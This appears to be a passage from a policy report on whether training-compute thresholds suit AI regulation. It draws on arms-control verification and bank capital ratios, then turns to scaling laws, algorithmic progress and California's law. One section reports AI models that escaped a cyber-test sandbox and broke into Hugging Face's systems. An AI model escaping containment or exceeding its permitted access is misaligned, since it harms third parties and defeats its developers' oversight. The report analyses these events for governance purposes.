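The cap did not cause this shift, since the United States had begun deploying MIRVs before the agreement. It had kept 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles since 1967, according to Russian Life (2007), while Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years. The freeze on launchers therefore stopped the Soviet missile buildup but let the United States keep adding warheads to its existing missiles. According to the American notes, the Soviets might not have intended to build more launchers anyway, but it was still valuable that they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

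*SALT Treaties* reports that in 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev informally agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles, this time including bombers. They also set a separate ceiling of 1,320 for missiles fitted with MIRVs.

### The size of nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet delegation had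 left the figure to the two leaders and expected it to fall between 100 and 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could have monitored any of the three American figures. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose 150 kilotons mainly because it interfered least with the US weapons programme. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger designs, including American warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield. The negotiators also wrote a companion treaty that applied the same limit to individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals, to prevent either side from disguising a weapons test as engineering.

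#### From magnitude to kilotons

Neither side could measure the other's yields directly. Seismic stations recorded the waves from an explosion, and analysts calculated a magnitude from the size of the waves, much as they would for an earthquake. They then used a formula based on past explosions of known yield to convert the magnitude into a yield in kilotons.

The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. An explosion of the same size at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock is cooler, produced a larger magnitude. The United States had known of the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

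Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction, called the bias, before using the formula. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions. With the bias included, it becomes

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 × (m − b) − 4.95

where Y is the yield in kilotons, m the measured magnitude and b the bias. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows how much the answer depends on b.

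| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (the US government's choice in 1977) | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan) | about 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | about 150 kilotons |

Changing the bias correction by a tenth of a point changes the estimated yield by about a third. With the government's correction, the Soviet Union was plainly cheating, while with a correction of 0.5 it was testing right at the limit. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the Air Force's scientific advisers had deliberately chosen a low correction, about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This increased the chance of mistaking legal tests for violations.

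From 1981 to 1990, US administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and used them to warn against signing treaties without ironclad verification. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear test detection*, the accusers put Soviet yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, while the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

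The evidence for a larger correction was strong. Evernden and Marsh compared the disputed waves, which travel through the body of the Earth, with waves that travel along its surface and are little affected by hot rock. They also used the body waves' arrival times. Both methods gave a bias of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan. Even so, five of the largest tests had estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons, and Evernden and Marsh could not say whether these tests had slightly exceeded the limit or the formula was slightly off.

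Officials also misread the margin of error. They described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600. A government could not control these errors, so it could not plan to cheat by relying on them.

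#### The joint experiment of 1988

The original treaty addressed the calibration problem by requiring each country, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area. But the US Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that yields could be measured, so the exchange that would have reduced those doubts did not happen until 1988.

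That year each country also let the other measure one explosion at its test site. Both were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Measuring at close range can also produce large errors. At yields near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

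American CORRTEX cables reportedly measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists, using the method Washington considered inadequate, estimated 140. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty, which may well be true given CORRTEX's claimed 30% margin of error.

*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites press reports that the American and Soviet teams measured the Kazakhstan explosion on site at 115 and 122 kilotons. These figures fitted the seismic formulas that Sykes and colleagues had already developed for the area. The experiment provided an independently measured yield to compare with a seismic signal from the Soviet site, which the dispute had lacked, although both governments kept the official figures secret. Sykes's formula for part of the site, fitted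 to tests around the world with announced yields, converts a magnitude of 6.2 to almost exactly 150 kilotons.

The treaty took effect in December 1990 with seismic monitoring, close-range measurement and on-site inspection, according to the Arms Control Association. Van der Vink and Paine, who supported a complete test ban, argue that opponents of a ban had prolonged the dispute over yields to delay it. Whatever the motive, seismic evidence for a larger correction had existed since the early 1970s, and better science alone did not end the dispute.

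### Bank capital

Banking offers the most direct comparison between a crude measure and an attempt to estimate risk. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. Regulators can compare it with the bank's assets in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / (each asset × its risk weight, added up)

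Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $50 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $50 billion of business loans with a risk weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If it sells the bonds and lends the proceeds to businesses, the bank becomes riskier. Its risk-weighted ratio falls to 4%, but its leverage ratio stays at 4%. If it instead keeps its original assets and persuades its regulator that the loans deserve a weight of only 50%, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16%, even though the bank is no safer.

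Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, used only five risk weights when regulators adopted it in 1988. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks calculate many of the weights with their own models and offered lower capital requirements as an incentive to do so. Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimate in *The dog and the frisbee* that a large bank's calculations could involve several million parameters, often fitted to only a few years or decades of data. After the financial crisis, Basel III added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%.

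#### Which ratio predicted failure?

Haldane and Madouros, both at the Bank of England, compared banks' ratios at the end of 2006 with how the banks fared in the crisis. Their main sample was about 100 banks worldwide with assets above $100 billion. They counted as failures the 37 that had gone into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention. They then repeated the comparison for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 had failed.

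| Sample | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large global banks | Lower in banks that failed, significant at the 1% level | No significant relationship |
| US insured banks | No significant relationship | Lower in banks that failed, significant at the 1% level |

Among the large banks, the leverage ratio clearly predicted failure better than the more elaborate measure that regulators had designed for them. The banks that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived. In the statistical model, each extra percentage point was associated with roughly 30% lower odds of failure.

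This comparison is weak evidence against Basel II because most countries had not yet put Basel II into effect at the end of 2006. The risk-weighted ratios came largely from Basel I's simple weights, along with the models banks already used for their trading. The comparison shows that official risk weights did badly, but it barely tests Basel II's new credit models.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for why the result reversed for American banks. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Alternatively, the leverage ratio may have lost its value because US regulators already enforced one, which gave banks a reason to choose riskier assets.

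The second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This explanation fits what Haldane and Madouros found when they put both ratios into the same model. Among American banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. Those banks must have held assets with higher risk weights, so riskier assets did go with more failures, and a leverage ratio alone would have missed this pattern. Among global banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, by contrast, those with officially safer assets failed more often, which suggests that the weights did not reflect which assets were safe.

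Haldane and Madouros also tested whether complexity helped predict failures among small banks. They fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health to random samples of banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. Small banks evidently weren't so simple that more detail always helped, which makes the Goodhart explanation somewhat more plausible but doesn't prove it.

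Other studies had mixed results. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both the leverage and risk-weighted ratios mattered for smaller ones. But Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in some circumstances.

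A simple ratio also seems to encourage banks to hold riskier assets, though the effect may be small. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found in a theoretical model and in data on EU banks that a leverage requirement leads the banks it constrains to take slightly more risk. The extra capital more than offset this, so the banks were less likely to fail. A measure can therefore be worth enforcing even if it becomes a less reliable predictor.

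Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give the two ratios equal standing, since a bank that shifts into riskier assets to satisfy one will look worse on the other. They also thought a 3% minimum leverage ratio was too low. A ratio of about 4% best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and protecting the largest banks from failure in that crisis would have required more than 7%. To make risk weights easier to compare, they suggested repeating internationally a 2009 British exercise in which the regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same hypothetical portfolio. This would test banks' models roughly as the 1988 experiment tested seismic formulas.

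### Effort moves to what the rule leaves out

Goodhart's law describes the banks and the treaty cruisers well, because the rules changed what banks bought and what navies built. It fits the two nuclear agreements less well. The United States already wanted MIRVs in 1972, and its defense secretary insisted on a test limit that would not block future warheads. The parties could agree on these limits partly because they left each side's most valued plans alone. An agreed limit may therefore restrain very little from the start, even if nobody tries to get around it.

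Negotiators and regulators usually responded by counting something else as well: cruisers in 1930, MIRVs in 1974 and unweighted assets in Basel III. They made each addition after the parties had exploited a gap in the existing measure or suffered from it. The exception is the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which shows that negotiators can close a gap early if they foresee it and neither side badly wants to keep it open.

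Daley expects AI agreements to run into similar trouble. Daley's example is a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Such a deal would miss gains from inference compute and better algorithms. A limit on pretraining loss would also miss abilities added in post-training.

The two governments would also have to decide the smallest hidden training run their monitors must be able to detect, and with what probability. Daley compares this decision to the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement cannot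 be verified.

Daley limits the comparison to methods of verification. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither would get ahead, but a country that expects a lasting lead in AI has much less reason to accept that.

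## How well does training compute track capability and harm?

Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. It works only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and if more capable models generally do more harm. Compute tracks capability closely while training methods stay the same, but less closely when comparing models from different developers or years. Capability tracks harm even less closely, because harm also depends on who can use a model, which safeguards are switched on and how well potential targets are defended.

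### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

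L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the pretraining loss and P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The first term is a floor: text is never fully predictable, so some loss would remain however large the model. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

Since compute is roughly 6 × P × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the split that gives the lowest loss, the formula reduces to

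L ≈ 1.69 + 0.109 × (C / 10^26)^−0.154

so the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of it. The last column of the table converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
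|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 14.8% |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 15.8% |
| 10^26 | 1.799 | 16.5% |
| 10^27 | 1.767 | 17.1% |

These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Researchers at Epoch AI re-analysed the same data in 2024 and got different constants, with each tenfold increase in compute removing about a third of the loss above the floor. With either set of constants, the loss falls smoothly through 10^25 and 10^26, so a scaling law cannot show where to put a threshold.

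Going from the EU's threshold to California's also raises the typical probability by less than one percentage point, but small gains in reliability add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task without error about 13% of the time, and at 99% it does so about 37% of the time. We can't tell from the loss alone which tasks a model can complete, so a rule based on compute also needs evidence that lower loss goes with better performance on tests.

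### Do test scores rise with compute?

Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) provided some of that evidence in *Safetywashing* while investigating their suspicion that developers were presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They needed a single measure of general capability, so they collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

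They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that best captures how the models differ. One such average explained most of the variation across the tests, and it rose with training compute. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and had usually taken more compute to train.

Scores on many safety tests followed the same component, which was the paper's main criticism of them. Models with higher general scores also did better on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. This result is more relevant to a compute threshold because it shows that compute tracked at least one kind of dangerous knowledge, although answering questions about a weapon takes far less ability than building one.

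The correlation is less helpful near a threshold. Ren and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to the best of 2024, and almost any measure of size will separate the top of such a wide range from the bottom. A regulator has to separate a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, and a difference in data or technique can easily outweigh that difference in compute.

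According to Heim and Koessler, post-training and similar improvements can raise a model's capabilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a developer pretrained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then improved it by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, the model would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the unimproved model would exceed California's threshold.

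### A first filter, or the wrong measure?

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, with later tests determining which safeguards a model needs. The filter should let regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. It has to be cheap and work early, which rules out risk estimates and most capability tests. Compute also tracks cost, and a company that can pay for a very large training run can usually pay for safety tests too, so the burden falls on the developers best able to bear it.

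Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, tool use and more inference compute can all improve a model without a large increase in training compute. Scaling laws predict loss, but they are much less reliable at predicting when a particular skill will appear. Hooker therefore doubts that anyone can choose a compute threshold in advance that will separate dangerous models from safe ones. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker would rather they adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

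One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year with only 8 billion. Llama 3 8B was about 22 times smaller but used about a fifth of the compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP on 15 trillion. Ranking the two models by compute would still place the weaker one higher.

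Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Those laws mostly use compute to decide who must notify the government, test their models and secure them. The reply is fair on this point. A first filter doesn't need to rank every model correctly, but the most capable models do have to be above the threshold. Falcon and Llama 3 8B were both below every major threshold for general-purpose models, and neither was the most capable model of its time.

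In 2024 it seemed safe to assume that training compute tracked capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from that autumn, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It proposed setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it for dangerous capabilities, and raising the threshold if the tests found none. The article conceded that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, might signal that training compute was becoming less important.

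### Frontier models below the threshold

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote in a post that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of them were among the most capable models available. This is stronger evidence against a fixed threshold than Hooker's examples, because these are the models the threshold is supposed to catch.

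It also departs from the trend many people relied on. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest models of 2026 would take more than 10^27 FLOP. Some training runs may well have been that large, but a developer could evidently reach the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute.

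McCandlish gave no total for any individual model and did not explain how Anthropic had counted. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, but would appear to fall below it if Anthropic counted only pretraining. Without totals, readers also cannot tell how many of the models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

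Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of counting compute was not critical, because compute was growing so fast that a large model would soon be far above any threshold. But if frontier models stay close to 10^26 FLOP for years, the counting method can determine whether the law covers them.

Anthropic is probably still covered, because McCandlish's "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold. National Law Review explains that California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, so one is enough. But the duties attached to a particular frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report at release, would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if it were more capable than one above it. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would not be covered at all.

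All of this is consistent with the scaling laws. With the same methods and data, Anthropic would presumably have got a better model from more compute. But a scaling law describes how performance changes with compute when the method is fixed, while a legal threshold applies to developers who use different methods in different years. Better algorithms are one likely reason why capability has diverged from training compute.

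### Small biological models and large harmless ones

Training compute is an especially poor guide to capability and harm when comparing models from different domains. Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new proteins. These models need much less compute than a leading chatbot because they don't have to learn human languages, programming and general knowledge. Developers can therefore do useful work with fewer parameters and often with less data, and compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data.

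Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is one of the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a forty-fifth of California's threshold. The protein model ESM3 took about half as much. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, allowed for this with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one.

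Even among biological models, training compute can be a poor guide to the potential for misuse. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data, and the model performs poorly on them. Including those genomes would have increased the potential for misuse considerably with very little change in compute. A specialised biological model isn't automatically more dangerous than a general chatbot, however. It mostly helps people who already have scientific training and a laboratory, whereas a chatbot may contain less biological knowledge but can explain it to a beginner.

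Models trained with a lot of compute can also be harmless. A developer might use 10^26 FLOP to train a weather forecasting model, or waste compute on poor data. Models above a threshold can also fall behind over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute is above the EU's threshold, but a 2024 Transformer article expressed confidence that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon, and models trained with much less compute have since overtaken it.

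California's definition covers only models trained on a broad data set, so it excludes a weather model. It would also exclude most biological models, however much compute they used.

### From capability to harm

The harm a model can do can change after training, even though its training compute stays the same. A model is more dangerous when four million strangers can use it than when its only users are four people with no wish to attack anyone. A capable model with filters that block requests for help with an attack can be less dangerous to release than a weaker model without them. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of attackers, along with society's defences, among the reasons a government might have for moving a compute threshold.

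Greater capability tends to increase the potential for harm because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, and because skills such as programming are also useful to criminals. But capability helps defenders too, and the balance can differ by domain. No formula comparable to a scaling law connects capability with harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

The harm a model does depends a lot on circumstances, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To find the answers to the test, the models left the closed environment they were running in and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI (2026) identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes a second, more capable model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

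Several factors that made the incident possible, or limited it, did not depend on training compute. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests for cyberattacks and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the same training compute with its usual safeguards in place. The models also used a substantial amount of inference compute to get out. Hugging Face's defences worked reasonably well, as its staff and their own AI agents had detected the activity and begun to contain it before OpenAI's teams made contact.

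#### Why California's law did not apply

California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The remark could refer to the law's compute threshold or to its separate threshold for the severity of an incident.

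The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The second depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face hack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury | No. The models broke into another company, and nobody reported an injury |
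| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. Nobody reported damage on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

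The definition of harm was therefore the main obstacle to requiring a report. It rules out the first three kinds of incident, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable under those headings. OpenAI's account gives no compute figures, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether either model passed 10^26 FLOP.

The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may not apply, though, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and, as KQED points out, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. The state would also have had to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe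 and that the models deceived OpenAI, when they may simply have got past a weak barrier.

The law applies to developers once they begin training a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that arises during development, so the prototype's unreleased status doesn't explain the outcome. In any case, OpenAI describes only one of the two models as pre-release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company has nevertheless asked the state to make the law more clearly cover models in training or evaluation.

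So the incident is weak evidence against using compute as a first filter, since California's compute threshold may have picked out both models correctly. The problem was the next condition, which required developers to report an incident only if it caused serious harm or fit a narrow category of deception. This kept the state from learning about near misses. Adding a second condition to a compute threshold reduces unnecessary reports, but each added condition can also exclude dangerous events.

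### What each kind of mistake costs

A false negative is a dangerous model, or a dangerous event, that the trigger misses. Besides allowing harm, it deprives the government of information. The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible because OpenAI chose to say so. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. By November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and nobody knows how many more went unreported.

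A threshold can also make people feel safer than they are. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". McCandlish's disclosure strengthens that objection.

A false positive is a harmless model that the trigger catches. Its developer pays for tests and paperwork, and officials spend time on it that they could have used elsewhere. Transformer's article argued that dropping compute thresholds and testing every new model directly would mean thousands of pointless evaluations, which many startups could not afford. Heim and Koessler add that the burden of a fixed threshold grows as computing gets cheaper, because smaller developers begin to cross it.

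When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, flagging a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, because later tests can clear a flagged model but a missed one may never be tested. This is another reason to set the threshold low when crossing it leads only to a report or an evaluation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 models in a year, that five are dangerous and that testing one costs $2 million.

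| Which models are tested? | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those above 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 3 | $20 million |
| Those above 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 4 | $80 million |
| All of them | 100 | 5 | $200 million |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 catches one more dangerous model for an extra $60 million, which is cheap if that model could have done billions of dollars of damage. Testing every model to find the fifth dangerous one costs another $120 million. If the fifth is a biological model, a separate threshold for biology might catch it for $10 million by adding only five models to the list.

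Lowering the threshold costs more if developers must halt development of models that cross it instead of testing them. Moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 catches the one dangerous model, but also 29 more harmless ones. If each unnecessary halt costs $500 million, catching the dangerous model costs $14.5 billion.

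## How fast do better algorithms erode a compute threshold?

A compute threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, but the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and training data. Estimates of the rate run from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. At threefold a year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold, would take about a ninth as much compute in two years. Because developers are also training larger models, a fixed threshold can cover more models every year and still miss more of the capabilities that worried the people who set it.

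### The arithmetic

Let C₀ be the compute needed today to reach some capability, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years the same capability takes

C = C₀ / g^t

and it falls below a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose g is 3 and the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Two years of progress divide that by 9, which leaves about 1.1 × 10^25. Five years divide it by 243, which leaves about 4 × 10^23. The capability drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. The result depends heavily on g.

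| Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after two years | Compute needed after five years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 4.9 years |
| 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1 year |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 7 months |

A single A100 chip could perform 1.3 × 10^17 operations in about seven minutes, so a rate of 60 can't last five years. The formula is safer over a year or two.

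xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With g at 3, other developers should be able to match it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about a year and a half, around the end of 2026. OpenAI took about a month. Its GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that the researcher Anson Ho wrote in February 2026. That would put GPT-5 close to California's threshold and Grok 4 far above it. Taken literally, a fivefold saving in a month is a 244-million-fold saving in a year. The likelier explanation is that some developers are simply better at training models than others, so comparing two models says little about g.

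### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to fit a scaling law that also allowed for steady improvement over time. It found that the compute needed to reach a set score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the formula, this makes g about 2.8, and probably between 1.8 and 5.3.

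That interval now looks too narrow, as Ho's essay for Epoch AI reports that it runs from 1.5 to 64 with updated data. The method also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any one date. If those with the most compute also have the best techniques, the method can attribute progress to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

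#### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. They trained small language models, removed one modern technique at a time, and measured how much extra compute a model needed to reach the same loss. Most techniques reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

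The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, the team estimated a 352-fold gap. Another factor of 3.7 came from Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers should train smaller models on more text. Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study had put the total at 22,000-fold.

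The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the 352-fold figure applies to training runs about 100,000 times larger, so it relies on a long extrapolation. The team also ran no experiments on training data and considered no techniques introduced after 2023.

If the finding holds, though, the erosion formula should be used with caution, because g depends on what the researcher compares new models with. The Transformer dates from 2017, but a developer who trains a larger one each year gains a larger advantage over the LSTM, and a study that uses the LSTM as its baseline counts this as yearly progress. Yet the compute needed to match last year's Transformer may not have fallen. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency advantage of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays at a factor of two when measured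 against an ordinary Transformer.

The LSTM is the wrong baseline because a regulator needs to know how soon developers will match today's models with less compute. A threshold may also erode in jumps. It could work well for several years and then lose most of its value when somebody finds a design that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM.

Some techniques show their value only in large experiments. A rule that stopped developers from training above a compute threshold would make these techniques harder to discover and less useful to them, so the threshold would erode more slowly. A reporting requirement would not have this effect, because developers could still train models as large as they liked.

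#### High and low estimates

Another method is to track the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a capability index. It fits a line to each level and averages the slopes, with weights the author chose by judgement, to get 60-fold a year. Ho's essay lists the median slope as 16-fold and the author's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

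This method comes closest to measuring the quantity in the formula, since it tracks how much compute developers need to match an existing capability level. But each line is based on only a few models, and one line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year.

At the other extreme, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates gains of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant, which excludes any gains from changing either. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year.

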